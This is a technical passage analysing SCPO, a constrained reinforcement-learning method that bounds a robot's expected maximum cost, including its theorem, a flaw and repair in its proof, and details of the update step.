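The agent should gamble if the first step had zero cost and play safe if it did not. That policy has an expected maximum cost of 1.15, compared with 1.2 for always gambling and 1.5 for always playing safe. Nägele and colleagues applied an earlier method that leaves the running maximum out of the state, and it produced the policy of always playing safe, the worst of the three.

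A policy in the original SCMDP depends on $s$ alone, so an agent that also sees $M$ can choose from more policies. The wider choice can bring more reward under the same limit, but it also has an unwelcome side effect, described below.

Exact value functions need the time step too. Let $V_t(s, M)$ be the expected sum of the increments from step $t$ onwards. It satisfies

$$V_t(s,M) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(C_t - M, 0) + V_{t+1}\big(s', \max(M, C_t)\big)\right], \qquad V_{H+1} = 0.$$

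Suppose the robot enters a hazard zone with probability 0.001 at each step, the cost of being inside is 1, and the running maximum $M$ is still 0. The expected future increase in $M$ is 0.63 with a thousand steps left and 0.01 with ten. A function of only $s$ and $M$ must return the same number in both cases.

The value functions in the SCPO paper have no time index. Those in the 2024 paper are labelled with the length of the episode, but this label does not count down as the episode runs. Zhao and colleagues list sensor inputs for their robots that include accelerometers, a compass and simulated lidar, but no clock. A network trained on these inputs can at best learn an average over the times when the robot visits a state, so its estimates will tend to be too low early in the episode and too high near the end.

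Discounting the increments would break the construction, because the terms cancel only if every increment has the same weight. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted increments in the example add up to about 0.40 instead of 0.5. The error is larger when the increments come later. Zhao and colleagues discount rewards by 0.99 per step in episodes of up to a thousand steps. If they discounted the increments as well, a first violation of size 1 at step 500 would count as less than 0.007, and a policy could satisfy almost any limit by delaying its violations.

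Veviurko and colleagues do use a discount, but apply it to each reward before taking the maximum. They need it to prove that their learning rule converges when episodes have no end. Discounting rewards this way does little harm if earlier rewards are better anyway, but discounting costs this way would understate late violations just as badly. An episode with a last step doesn't need the discount, since the recursion above can start at that step and work backwards.

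### The argument against one constraint per step

Zhao and colleagues argue against a separate constraint on every step because of the running time mentioned earlier, roughly $(n+H)^{2.37}$ for a linear version of the problem with $n$ policy parameters and horizon $H$. From this they conclude that the difficulty grows "nearly cubically" with the horizon, and they repeat the claim in 2024.

Their own settings make it possible to check how much the horizon contributes. The simplest robot, a point that moves on the ground, has 79 sensor inputs in the tasks with hazard zones, or 80 with the running maximum. The policy network has two hidden layers of 64 units and two outputs. That comes to

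$$(80 \times 64 + 64) + (64 \times 64 + 64) + (64 \times 2 + 2) = 9{,}474$$

parameters. An episode has at most a thousand steps. Going from one constraint to a thousand multiplies the estimate by $(10{,}474/9{,}475)^{2.37}$, which is about 1.27. So by the paper's own formula, constraining every step takes 27% longer than constraining one quantity. The horizon would have to reach about 3,200 steps before the time doubled, and growth gets close to cubic only when $H$ is much larger than $n$.

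The formula does not imply that the computation is infeasible in absolute terms either. Raising 10,474 to the power 2.37 gives about 3.4 billion, which is not many operations for a computer, although the formula omits constants that may be large. The formula is also only an upper bound on one algorithm's running time on a linear problem, so it cannot show that the problem is hard. Real policies are nonlinear, which makes an exact solution much harder. But nonlinearity also makes the problem with a single constraint harder, and SCPO handles that problem by approximation.

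A better argument for a single constraint is that cost estimates are noisy. In the SCPO experiments, the robot takes 30,000 steps between policy updates, which is 30 episodes if each runs to its full 1,000 steps. The estimated cost of step 700, for example, would then be an average of 30 numbers. With a separate constraint for each step, some of the thousand averages would exceed the limit by chance, and the update would keep correcting violations that did not exist. The expected maximum is also an average of 30 numbers, but a single constraint needs only that one estimate.

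This argument applies equally to the maximum and to other single numbers, such as the expected total excess over $w$, which can express the hard limit exactly. That total differs from $J_D$ in how it treats an agent that has already broken the rule.

### Repeat violations

After one violation of size 0.5, further violations up to 0.5 add nothing to $J_D$, however many there are. In the example episode, the robot incurs violations of 0.5 and then 0.3 in the last two steps, and both increments are zero.

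Suppose each step inside a hazard zone costs 1, the limit is 0.1 and an episode has a thousand steps. Under each of two policies, the robot enters a zone in one episode out of ten. Under the first policy it leaves after one step, while under the second it enters at the first step and stays until the end. The expected maximum cost is 0.1 for both policies, but the expected total is 0.1 for the first and 100 for the second. A budget on the total distinguishes the policies, and so does the sum of excesses, because both count every costly step.

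The optimal policy may well exploit this. Since $M$ is part of the state, the policy can treat hazard zones differently once the robot has been inside one. If the shortest route to the goal leads through several zones, the policy with the highest reward under the limit sends the robot straight through the rest after one violation. A related problem arises in training when the robot starts at the deepest point of a zone. The first step then sets the maximum, so $J_D$ is the same whether the robot leaves immediately or never.

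Research on maximum rewards has found the same indifference. Veviurko and colleagues list it as a strength, because an agent that has already collected the reward at a mediocre spot gains nothing by staying there and is freer to explore. In *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning*, Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues (2020) compared a standard agent with one trained on the maximum, using a small grid with gold mines. The standard agent learned the route with the highest total, 27.5, while the other learned a route with a total of 26.8 that included the single richest mine. They attribute the maximum-trained agent's poor totals early in training to its willingness to cross a row of squares with a penalty of 8 each. Such disregard for penalties is a concern when the maximum is used in a safety constraint.

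This does not matter when the first violation ends the episode or does all the damage, as when a robot drops a glass. It also does not matter for a policy that meets the hard limit, because that policy has no violations to repeat.

Sometimes the peak is what matters. Nägele and colleagues trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft in gusty wind without letting it get too fast, since high speed causes frictional heating. Some agents had a penalty on the maximum speed of the flight, and others had a penalty on the sum of the squared speeds. Across a range of penalty weights, the agents penalized on maximum speed reached a better trade-off between landing reward and top speed. This is a fair test of whether to train on the quantity one cares about. But the comparison scored only top speed, so it provides little evidence about which penalty is better for designers who also care how long the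 craft flies fast.

Zhao and colleagues set the limit to zero in their SCPO experiments. Meeting that limit would rule out repeat violations, but the policies only came close. For the point robot with eight hazard zones, the expected maximum ranged from about 0.01 to 0.05 during training, and the average total cost per episode was 0.14 in the final round. The total was roughly three times the maximum or more, so an episode with a violation typically contains several steps that incur a cost, because a robot takes more than one step to cross a zone. The total was still lower than the 0.29 reached in the same task by constrained policy optimization, the 2017 method by Achiam and colleagues. Ignoring repeat violations did no visible harm in this task, but a limit well above zero would be a harder test.

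A designer who cares about both the peak and the duration can impose two constraints, $J_D \le w$ and a budget on the total.

### Earlier work on maximum criteria

Control theorists have studied the running maximum since at least the late 1980s, and they too include it in the state. *Maximum Process Problems in Optimal Control Theory* (Peskir, 2005) considers a randomly moving particle that a controller can push up or down until it leaves a fixed interval. The controller tries to maximize the particle's highest point minus a penalty for the time taken. The best strategy always pushes with full force, and the direction depends on whether the particle is above or below a threshold that varies with the highest point so far.

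*Dynamic Programming and Error Estimates for Stochastic Control Problems with Maximum Cost* develops numerical methods and applies them to lookback options, which are financial contracts whose value depends on the highest or lowest price over a period. *Infinite Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control Problems with Running Maximum Cost* (Kröner, Picarelli and Zidani, 2018) covers processes that never end. These works solve differential equations on a grid, which becomes impractical for a robot with 80 inputs.

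Reinforcement learning researchers took up the problem separately. Quah and Quek adapted a standard learning rule to the maximum reward in 2006. Gottipati and colleagues did so again in 2020 for drug discovery, where a chemist wants the single best molecule from a search rather than the highest total over all candidates. Their rule estimates the value of an action as the larger of the immediate reward and the discounted value of what follows, with no running maximum in the state. The derivation moves an expectation inside a maximum, which is valid only if nothing is random.

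An example from Veviurko and colleagues, originally about rewards but equally valid for costs, shows how the rule from 2020 can fail. The first step always costs 6. At the second, a risky action costs 12 or 0 with equal probability, and a milder one costs 9 or 7 with equal probability. The expected maximum is 9 for the risky action and 8 for the milder one, so the milder action is better. Without discounting, the rule compares 6 with the average second cost. It gives the risky action a value of $\max(6, 6) = 6$ and the milder one a value of 8, so an agent trying to keep costs low would pick the risky action. When the rule is wrong, it always underestimates the expected maximum, which is worse for a safety method than overestimating it.

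Before 2023, another line of work, based on reachability analysis, had applied maximum-cost value functions to safety. According to Veviurko and colleagues, those methods were also limited to deterministic settings.

The two papers from 2024 removed that limitation for maximum rewards. Veviurko and colleagues took the extra state variable from Kröner and colleagues and changed the learning rule to match. Nägele and colleagues left the learning algorithm alone and changed the reward, using the same running maximum and the same increments as the MMDP, although their review of related work does not mention it. They also show how far the idea extends. For any function $f$ of the rewards in an episode, one can define the new reward at step $t$ as

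$$f(r_0,\dots,r_t) - f(r_0,\dots,r_{t-1}),$$

and the sum telescopes to $f$ of the whole episode. Storing all past rewards in the state always works, but then the state grows with every step. The maximum and the minimum need only one extra number. The ratio of the mean to the standard deviation, a common measure of investment performance, needs three.

So by 2023 neither the maximum as a criterion nor the running maximum as a state variable was new. The SCPO paper's contribution was to write the maximum as a sum of increments, constrain that sum while maximizing a separate reward, and allow for randomness in both the policy and the environment. In their 2024 paper, Zhao and colleagues explain that they wanted a sum because bounds already existed on how much a sum can change when the policy changes. They know of no comparable bound for a reachability value function, although it gives the same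 number at the start of an episode.

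## Bounding the largest cost of the next policy

SCPO trains a policy through many small updates. Before each update, the robot gathers episodes with the current policy, and the algorithm looks for a new policy that earns more reward within the cost limit. The robot hasn't run the new policy yet, so the algorithm has to predict its expected maximum cost, $J_D$, from the old policy's data. The SCPO paper provides an upper bound on that cost by adapting a bound for discounted totals from constrained policy optimization (CPO, 2017), which builds on trust region policy optimization (TRPO; Schulman et al., 2015).

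### Predicting a cost from old data

In an example with two steps, the robot first enters either a safe open area or a narrow passage beside a hazard zone. In the passage, it then drives either slowly, at zero cost, or fast, which takes it 1 cm into the zone. The old policy $\pi$ picks the passage with probability 0.1 and, once there, drives fast with probability 0.1, so $J_D(\pi) = 0.01$. The new policy $\pi'$ doubles both probabilities, so $J_D(\pi') = 0.04$.

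An identity that Schulman and colleagues take from a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford links the two numbers. In the notation of the MMDP, where $\hat{s}$ is the state with the running maximum added, it is

$$J_D(\pi') = J_D(\pi) + \sum_{t=0}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\hat{s}_t\sim\pi',\,a_t\sim\pi'}\left[A_D^{\pi}(\hat{s}_t,a_t)\right].$$

Here $A_D^\pi$ is the old policy's advantage, computed from cost increments instead of rewards. The advantage of an action is the expected increment plus the expected change in the value of the state. When we add up the advantages over an episode, all the state values cancel except the first, which leaves the new policy's total minus the old policy's.

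In the example, the expected cost rises by 0.01 at the fork because the new policy picks the passage more often, and by 0.1 in the passage because it drives fast more often. The new policy reaches the passage with probability 0.2, so its expected maximum is $0.01 + 0.01 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.04$, as it should be.

Both policies are known, so the algorithm can reweight the recorded actions by how much more or less likely the new policy is to choose them. But how often the new policy will reach each state is unknown, so TRPO, CPO and SCPO all use the old policy's states. For the example, that gives a prediction of $0.01 + 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.03$, which is 0.01 too low because it leaves out the combined effect of two changes: the new policy is riskier in the passage and also goes there more often.

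The error is much smaller for small changes. If the new policy raised both probabilities from 0.1 to 0.11, the prediction would be off by 0.0001, because the error is the product of the two changes. Schulman and colleagues point out that, in general, the prediction has the same value and gradient as the true quantity at the current policy. A sufficiently small update is therefore safe, but we can't tell from the gradient how small it has to be. To work that out, we need a measure of the distance between policies and a bound on the error in terms of that distance.

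### Distances between policies, and the bounds of TRPO and CPO

The total variation (TV) between two policies in a state is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities:

$$D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s] = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a |\pi'(a|s) - \pi(a|s)|.$$

It is 0 if the policies are identical and 1 if they never choose the same action. At the fork it is 0.1, the amount of probability that moves from the open area to the passage.

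The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities:

$$D_{KL}(\pi'\|\pi)[s] = \sum_a \pi'(a|s)\,\log\frac{\pi'(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}.$$

KL divergence depends on the order of its two arguments. At the fork, it is about 0.044 in this direction and 0.037 in the other. Trust-region methods use KL divergence because, for small updates, it is close to a quadratic function of the network's weights, which makes the optimization manageable. Pinsker's inequality, $D_{TV} \le \sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$, uses KL divergence to bound the total variation distance.

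For TRPO, Schulman and colleagues proved a lower bound on the reward of the new policy. If $L_\pi(\pi')$ is the prediction from the old policy's states, $\alpha$ the largest total variation in any state and $\epsilon$ the largest absolute advantage of any action, then

$$J(\pi') \ge L_\pi(\pi') - \frac{4\gamma\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2 .$$

One of their two proofs can be pictured with two robots, one following each policy, that share their random numbers so that they choose the same action as often as possible. In any shared state they agree with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Until they first disagree, they are in the same state, so using the old policy's states introduces no error. An error therefore arises only if the robots disagreed earlier and the policies also differ in the current state, which is why $\alpha$ appears squared.

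At $\pi' = \pi$ the right-hand side equals the current reward, so a policy that maximizes it can't be worse than the current one. Schulman and colleagues found that a penalty this large makes the steps very small in practice. TRPO instead maximizes the prediction while keeping the KL divergence within a step size $\delta$. The policies that meet this condition form the trust region. Limiting the divergence separately in every state would take too many constraints, so TRPO limits its average over the visited states, which worked about as well in the TRPO experiments.

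The averaging was a heuristic until Achiam and colleagues proved a bound that contains the average distance instead of the largest. For a discounted cost it is

$$J_C(\pi') - J_C(\pi) \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi,\,a\sim\pi'}\left[A_C^\pi(s,a) + \frac{2\gamma\epsilon_C}{1-\gamma}\,D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]\right].$$

The weights $d^\pi(s)$ are the shares of discounted time that the old policy spends in each state, so they sum to 1. $\epsilon_C$ is also no larger than TRPO's $\epsilon$, because it is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the advantage averaged over the new policy's actions. A policy's advantages over itself average to zero, so $\epsilon_C$ shrinks as the policies get closer. The penalty is again a product of two small quantities, and bounding both by the largest total variation recovers the TRPO result.

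Long horizons make the penalty large. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor multiplying $\epsilon_C$ and the average total variation is $2 \times 0.99/0.01^2 = 19{,}800$. CPO leaves the penalty out of its constraint during training, so a new policy may exceed the budget $d$ by at most $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\epsilon_C/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is $1{,}980\,\epsilon_C$ when $\delta = 0.02$.

### The bound for the largest cost

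CPO's formula does not work for $J_D$, because cost increments have no discount and the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Zhao and colleagues use the length of the episode instead. Their Theorem 1 is

$$J_D(\pi') - J_D(\pi) \le \sum_{t=0}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\hat{s}_t\sim\pi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}\big[A_D^\pi(\hat{s}_t,a)\big] + 2(H+1)\,\epsilon_D\,D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[\hat{s}_t]\Big],$$

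where

$$\epsilon_D = \max_{\hat{s}}\big|\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}[A_D^\pi(\hat{s},a)]\big| .$$

The first part is the prediction from the old policy's states, and the rest is an allowance for its error.

To prove the theorem, let $\bar{d}^\pi(\hat{s})$ be the expected number of steps that the old policy spends in state $\hat{s}$ during an episode. The prediction is wrong only because it uses $\bar{d}^\pi$ where it should use $\bar{d}^{\pi'}$. Since the expected advantage in any state is between $-\epsilon_D$ and $\epsilon_D$, the error is at most $\epsilon_D$ times the sum of the absolute differences between the two visit counts. A lemma then bounds that sum:

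$$\sum_{\hat{s}}\big|\bar{d}^{\pi'}(\hat{s}) - \bar{d}^{\pi}(\hat{s})\big| \le 2(H+1)\sum_{t=0}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\hat{s}_t\sim\pi}\big[D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[\hat{s}_t]\big].$$

In a state where the total variation is 0.1, the change of policy diverts at most 0.1 of the probability to different next states. The sum counts this amount twice, once for the states that lose probability and once for the states that gain it, which gives the factor 2. The diverted probability then follows the new policy until the episode ends, and it can make the visit counts differ at every remaining step. An episode has $H+1$ steps, so each diversion counts at most $H+1$ times. The proof for CPO has the same structure, except that the discounted future adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ rather than $H+1$.

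In the two-step example, the total variation is 0.1 at the fork and 0.1 in the passage, which the old policy reaches with probability 0.1. The weighted sum is therefore $0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.11$. With $\epsilon_D = 0.1$, the allowance is $2 \times 2 \times 0.1 \times 0.11 = 0.044$. Adding this to the prediction of 0.03 gives an upper bound of 0.074, while the true value is 0.04.

Some of that slack is avoidable. A different action at step $t$ can affect only the $H-t$ steps that follow, so $H-t$ could replace $H+1$ inside the sum. The change in driving speed would then add nothing to the allowance, because no decision comes after it, and the upper bound would fall to 0.05. In a long episode where the policies differ equally at every step, this replacement would cut the allowance roughly in half.

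Zhao and colleagues published two versions of the proof. In one, they leave out the discount from the start. In the other, they prove a bound for every $\gamma$ below 1, with $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^{H+1}$ in place of $H+1$, and then let $\gamma$ approach 1. Because the episode is finite, each side is a finite sum that changes smoothly with $\gamma$, so an inequality that holds for every $\gamma$ below 1 also holds at 1.

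The argument needs the time step to be part of the state because it treats the process as having no states after step $H$. Without the time step, the same state could occur at step 3, where the episode continues, and at step $H$, where it stops, and a single set of transition probabilities could not describe both. The theorem is correct for an MMDP whose state includes the time step, but the robots' states in the experiments don't include it.

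A more general form of the theorem helps a little. It holds for any function $f$ in place of the true value function, including a network that ignores the time, provided that $\epsilon_D$ is the largest absolute expected value of $D + f(\hat{s}') - f(\hat{s})$ under the new policy. With the true value function, $\epsilon_D$ goes to zero as the policies get closer, but with an inaccurate network, the network's worst error in any state limits how small it can get.

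The horizon enters the bound twice, as the factor $H+1$ and through the sum over $H+1$ steps. If the total variation is $x$ at every step, the allowance is $2(H+1)^2\epsilon_D x$, or $2{,}000{,}000\,\epsilon_D x$ for a thousand steps. This coefficient is much larger than the 19,800 for CPO, but the two aren't directly comparable because $\epsilon_D$ and $\epsilon_C$ are on different scales. If no step costs more than 1, a discounted total with $\gamma = 0.99$ can reach 100, while the maximum can't exceed 1, so CPO's $\epsilon_C$ may be a hundred times larger.

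Even so, the bound can be uninformative unless $x$ is very small. With costs between 0 and 1, $\epsilon_D$ can be as large as the total variation. The allowance can then reach $2{,}000{,}000\,x^2$, which exceeds 1 once $x$ is above about 0.0007. Beyond that point, the theorem may guarantee only that the expected maximum is below some number greater than 1, which is already true because no cost exceeds 1.

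Zhao and colleagues call their result the first finite-horizon variant of the policy improvement theorem, although adapting CPO's proof took little more than recounting the remaining steps. *e-COP*, a later method for constrained tasks with a fixed end, also uses a lemma about the difference between two policies over a finite episode. *e-COP* claims that no earlier policy optimization algorithm existed for tasks with a fixed end, with or without constraints, but this overlooks SCPO.

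### From total variation to KL divergence

SCPO limits the KL divergence, so the total variation in Theorem 1 has to go. CPO's paper makes this replacement in two moves. Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation in each state, and Jensen's inequality moves the average inside the square root, because an average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) had already used the same two moves to bound the worst-case loss from a TRPO update. Zhao and colleagues cite CPO's paper for their version:

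$$\sum_{t=0}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\hat{s}_t\sim\pi}\big[D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[\hat{s}_t]\big] \le \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\sum_{t=0}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\hat{s}_t\sim\pi}\big[D_{KL}(\pi'\|\pi)[\hat{s}_t]\big]}\,.$$

However, CPO's weights add up to 1, whereas the sums here run over $H+1$ steps. Jensen's inequality therefore gives an extra factor of $\sqrt{H+1}$ on the right-hand side, and the bound is false without it. The counterexample and repair below are not from the paper, but both are short enough to check by hand.

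Suppose an episode has four steps, and at each step the old policy chooses between two actions with probability 0.5 each, while the new policy chooses them with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49. At every step the total variation is 0.01 and the KL divergence is about 0.0002. The left side is then $4 \times 0.01 = 0.04$ and the right side is $\sqrt{0.0008/2} = 0.02$, so the left side is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{4} = 2$. For a thousand steps, the factor would be $\sqrt{1000}$, or about 32.

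The error turns out to matter less than that. The total variations at the four steps add up to 0.04, but the sequences of four actions that the two policies produce differ by a total variation of only about 0.015, since a change at one step often offsets a change at another. Comparing whole episodes avoids the overcounting. Let $P_\pi$ be the probability distribution over episodes under the old policy. The environment responds to a given action in the same way under both policies, so its probabilities cancel in the ratio $P_\pi/P_{\pi'}$, and the logarithm of the ratio is a sum over the individual actions. Hence

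$$D_{KL}(P_\pi\|P_{\pi'}) = \sum_{t=0}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\hat{s}_t\sim\pi}\big[D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi')[\hat{s}_t]\big].$$

If $K$ stands for this sum, Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation between the two distributions over episodes by $\sqrt{K/2}$. An episode determines the state at each of its steps, so the distributions of the state at step $t$ can't differ by more than the distributions of whole episodes do. Adding up the $H+1$ steps bounds the difference in visit counts by $2(H+1)\sqrt{K/2}$, and the error of the prediction is at most $\epsilon_D$ times that:

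$$J_D(\pi') \le J_D(\pi) + \sum_{t=0}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\hat{s}_t\sim\pi,\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_D^\pi(\hat{s}_t,a)\big] + 2(H+1)\,\epsilon_D\sqrt{\frac{K}{2}}\,.$$

The last term has the same form as in SCPO, with no extra factor. The final bound holds without the faulty inequality, which is an intermediate step.

The remaining discrepancy is that the repair measures the divergence from the old policy to the new one, while the SCPO paper uses the reverse. The direction makes no difference for Pinsker's inequality alone, as *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) notes in its discussion of the TRPO bound. It matters for the sum over an episode because the reverse divergence between whole episodes is a sum over the states that the new policy visits, and the algorithm has no data from those states.

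For small updates, the two directions of the divergence are nearly equal. For example, both are about 0.0002 for the probabilities 0.5 and 0.51. SCPO also computes its updates with a quadratic approximation of the divergence, which is the same in both directions. The published bound is therefore probably close to correct for the updates SCPO makes. A strict proof would require reversing the divergence or accepting the factor $\sqrt{H+1}$.

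The paper also places the last term inconsistently. One formula puts it inside the sum over steps, so it is counted $H+1$ times. That bound is true, since $H+1$ is more than the missing factor of $\sqrt{H+1}$, but it is too loose to be of much practical use for long episodes. The constraint in the algorithm counts the term once.

### The size of the last term in the experiments

Zhao and colleagues set the step size to $\delta = 0.02$. For an episode of the full 1,000 steps, the last term is

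$$2 \times 1{,}000 \times \epsilon_D \times \sqrt{0.02/2} = 200\,\epsilon_D .$$

The figure above assumes that $\delta$ limits the sum of the divergences over an episode, as the paper's formulas require. TRPO and CPO instead limit the average per step. If SCPO's code does the same, the sum can reach 20, and the formula gives about $6{,}300\,\epsilon_D$. An allowance of $2{,}000\,\epsilon_D$ is always enough because total variation never exceeds 1, but this is still ten times the figure above.

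Zhao and colleagues describe the bound as tight, in the formal sense that both sides are zero when the new policy equals the old one. This does not help in judging an actual update. They also tested the bound on Point-Hazard-8, a task with the point robot and eight hazard zones, by plotting the surrogate bound, computed with the previous policy, against the true value of $J_D$ throughout training. The true value ranged from 0.01 to 0.05. The two curves overlapped slightly early in training, which they attribute to approximation errors. After that, the surrogate bound stayed about 0.001 above the true value.

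If the plotted curve included the full last term, this gap tightly restricts $\epsilon_D$. The gap equals $200\,\epsilon_D$ minus the amount by which the prediction from the old policy's states was too low. Unless that prediction was close to its worst case at nearly every update, $\epsilon_D$ was around $0.001/200 = 0.000005$.

That is a very small number for a maximum over all states. Suppose that, at the edge of a hazard zone, two ways of steering differ by 0.01 in the expected maximum cost. With $\epsilon_D = 0.000005$, an update could move at most 0.0005 of the probability from one to the other. By comparison, a divergence of 0.02 spread evenly over a thousand steps allows a total variation of about 0.003 at each step. An update meant to reduce intrusions would then have to change the policy least in the states where the choice of action affects the cost most. The identity at the start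 of this section would also imply that no update changed $J_D$ by more than $1{,}000 \times 0.000005 = 0.005$.

The episodes were probably much shorter than a thousand steps, because the environment resets when the robot reaches the goal. Dividing SCPO's average cost per episode in the final round, 0.14, by its average cost per step over all of training, 0.0020, gives about 70 steps. This estimate is rough because the averages cover different periods, but the true figure is likely to be nearer a hundred than a thousand. If the plotted curve used a horizon of 100 steps, the last term would be $20\,\epsilon_D$, and $\epsilon_D$ would be about 0.00005, which is still small but easier to believe.

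Another possibility is that the plotted $\epsilon_D$ was not a maximum. An algorithm can't compute the maximum over all states from a limited sample of episodes, so it has to use a substitute. Zhao and colleagues report in their 2024 paper on SCPO's successor that they replaced similar maxima with averages over states because training then converged better and more stably. An average of the advantages would be much closer to zero than their largest absolute value, which would explain the narrow gap. In that case, the curve would not be a guaranteed upper bound.

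The plot may also have left out the last term, in which case the gap of 0.001 measures only how accurate the prediction from the old policy's states was, not how tight the bound in Theorem 1 is. The early overlap fits either explanation, since exact values of the full bound can never fall below the true cost, but noise in the estimates could also have caused it. The description of the experiment gives no value for $\epsilon_D$, so a reader can't tell which explanation is right.

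## The SCPO update and what it guarantees

At each update, SCPO searches for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose surrogate bound on the expected maximum cost is at most $w$.

### The problem behind each update

Ideally, the algorithm would compare all policies within a distance $\delta$ of the current policy $\pi_k$ and pick the one with the highest $J(\pi)$ that also satisfies $J_D(\pi) \le w$. Zhao and colleagues replace both quantities with predictions from the current policy's data:

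$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{s}\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\pi_k}(\hat{s},a)\big]$$

subject to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\hat{s}_t\sim\pi_k}\big[D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k)[\hat{s}_t]\big] \le \delta,$$

$$J_D(\pi_k) + \sum_{t=0}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\hat{s}_t\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_D^{\pi_k}(\hat{s}_t,a)\big] + 2(H+1)\,\epsilon_D\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{2}} \le w .$$

The last term on the left is the allowance for prediction error, with the divergence at its highest permitted value.

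CPO leaves the allowance out. Achiam and colleagues considered an update that penalizes divergence in both the objective and the constraint, and showed that it never reduces reward or exceeds the budget if the first policy is within the budget. They dropped it because the penalties are so large that the steps might be tiny. In most of their experiments, they instead built a safety margin into the cost by adding a learned model's estimate of the probability that the robot will soon enter an unsafe state. SCPO keeps the allowance for the cost but not for the reward.

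The allowance depends on the policy $\pi$ and is zero when $\pi = \pi_k$. If $J_D(\pi_k) \le w$, the current policy therefore meets the constraint, and the problem has at least one solution.

The implementation loses this property. It treats the allowance as a constant and combines it with the other known terms:

$$c = J_D(\pi_k) + 2(H+1)\,\epsilon_D\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{2}} - w .$$

With 100-step episodes and $\delta = 0.02$, the allowance is $20\,\epsilon_D$. If $w = 0.05$ and $J_D(\pi_k) = 0.03$, any $\epsilon_D$ above 0.001 makes $c$ positive, and the algorithm treats $\pi_k$ as violating the limit even though it satisfies it.

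### From episodes to a proposed step

An update starts with 30,000 steps of experience under the current policy. The algorithm records the running maximum and the increment at each step. It then fits two neural networks, one that predicts future reward and one that predicts future increments, and uses them to estimate the advantages of the recorded actions:

$$A \approx R + \gamma V(\hat{s}') - V(\hat{s}), \qquad A_D \approx D + V_D(\hat{s}') - V_D(\hat{s}).$$

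Suppose the network predicts that the maximum will rise by 0.1 from the current state. The robot then takes an action whose cost raises the maximum by 0.3, and the network predicts a further rise of 0.02 from the next state. The action's cost advantage is $0.3 + 0.02 - 0.1 = 0.22$.

The settings also include an "advantage discount factor", which suggests that the code blends such estimates over several steps. CPO does the same. For the more complex robots, Achiam and colleagues found that leaving the cost advantages undiscounted made the estimated cost gradient far too large and led to unsafe steps, so they settled on a factor of 0.5 for costs. Zhao and colleagues give 0.95 in their text and 0.97 in their table of settings, with no separate value for costs.

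The exact problem is too hard to solve over thousands of network weights, so SCPO simplifies it in the same way as CPO. Let $x$ be the change in the weights, $g$ the gradient of the predicted reward and $b$ the gradient of the predicted cost. Near the current policy, both predictions are roughly linear in $x$. The KL divergence and its gradient are zero at $x = 0$, so the simplest useful approximation is quadratic, with a matrix $F$ of second derivatives. The result is

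$$\max_x\; g^\top x \quad\text{subject to}\quad c + b^\top x \le 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}x^\top F x \le \delta .$$

Since $c$ refers to a whole episode, $b$ has to be the gradient of a sum over the steps of an episode. It appears in the pseudocode as an expectation over sampled states and actions, which a programmer could easily read as an average per step. With 70-step episodes, that reading would make $b$ 70 times too small relative to $c$, and the algorithm would often find no step in the trust region that could meet the limit.

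Duality reduces the search to two non-negative numbers, $\lambda$ and $\nu$. The best step has the form

$$x = \frac{1}{\lambda}F^{-1}(g - \nu b).$$

$\nu$ is a penalty weight on the cost, like the Lagrange multiplier in the first section, and $\lambda$ scales the step to fit the trust region. CPO and SCPO recompute $\nu$ at every update, whereas methods with an adjustable multiplier carry it over from the previous update, so it can lag behind changes in the policy. For a single constraint, Achiam and colleagues give a formula for $\nu$ and $\lambda$. They also avoid inverting $F$, which has about 90 million entries for the point robot's network, by approximating $F^{-1}g$ and $F^{-1}b$ with the conjugate gradient method, an iterative way to solve linear equations.

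A policy with two weights shows how the step changes with $c$. The first controls speed, and the second controls how much clearance the robot leaves around hazards. Let $g = (1, 0)$, so only speed brings reward, and $b = (0.6, -0.8)$, so speed raises the cost and clearance lowers it. If $F$ is the identity matrix and $\delta = 0.02$, the trust region is a circle with radius $\sqrt{2\delta} = 0.2$.

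| $c$ | Penalty weight $\nu$ | Step (speed, clearance) | Predicted reward change | Predicted cost change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | (0.20, 0) | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| 0 | 0.6 | (0.16, 0.12) | +0.16 | 0 |
| 0.16 | 1.67 | (0, 0.20) | 0 | −0.16 |
| 0.2 | no finite value | (−0.12, 0.16) | −0.12 | −0.20 |

When the constraint has plenty of slack, the robot speeds up. At $c = 0$ it can still gain reward by trading some speed for clearance. As $c$ grows, reducing the cost uses up more of the trust region, and at $c = 0.2$ only one step in the region meets the constraint.

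### Recovery and the line search

If $c$ is above 0.2 in the example, no step in the trust region meets the constraint. In general this happens when $c > \sqrt{2\delta\, b^\top F^{-1} b}$, because the right-hand side is the largest predicted cost reduction that the trust region allows. SCPO then uses CPO's recovery step, which ignores the reward and reduces the predicted cost as much as possible:

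$$x = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top F^{-1} b}}\;F^{-1}b .$$

In the example this is again (−0.12, 0.16), however large $c$ is.

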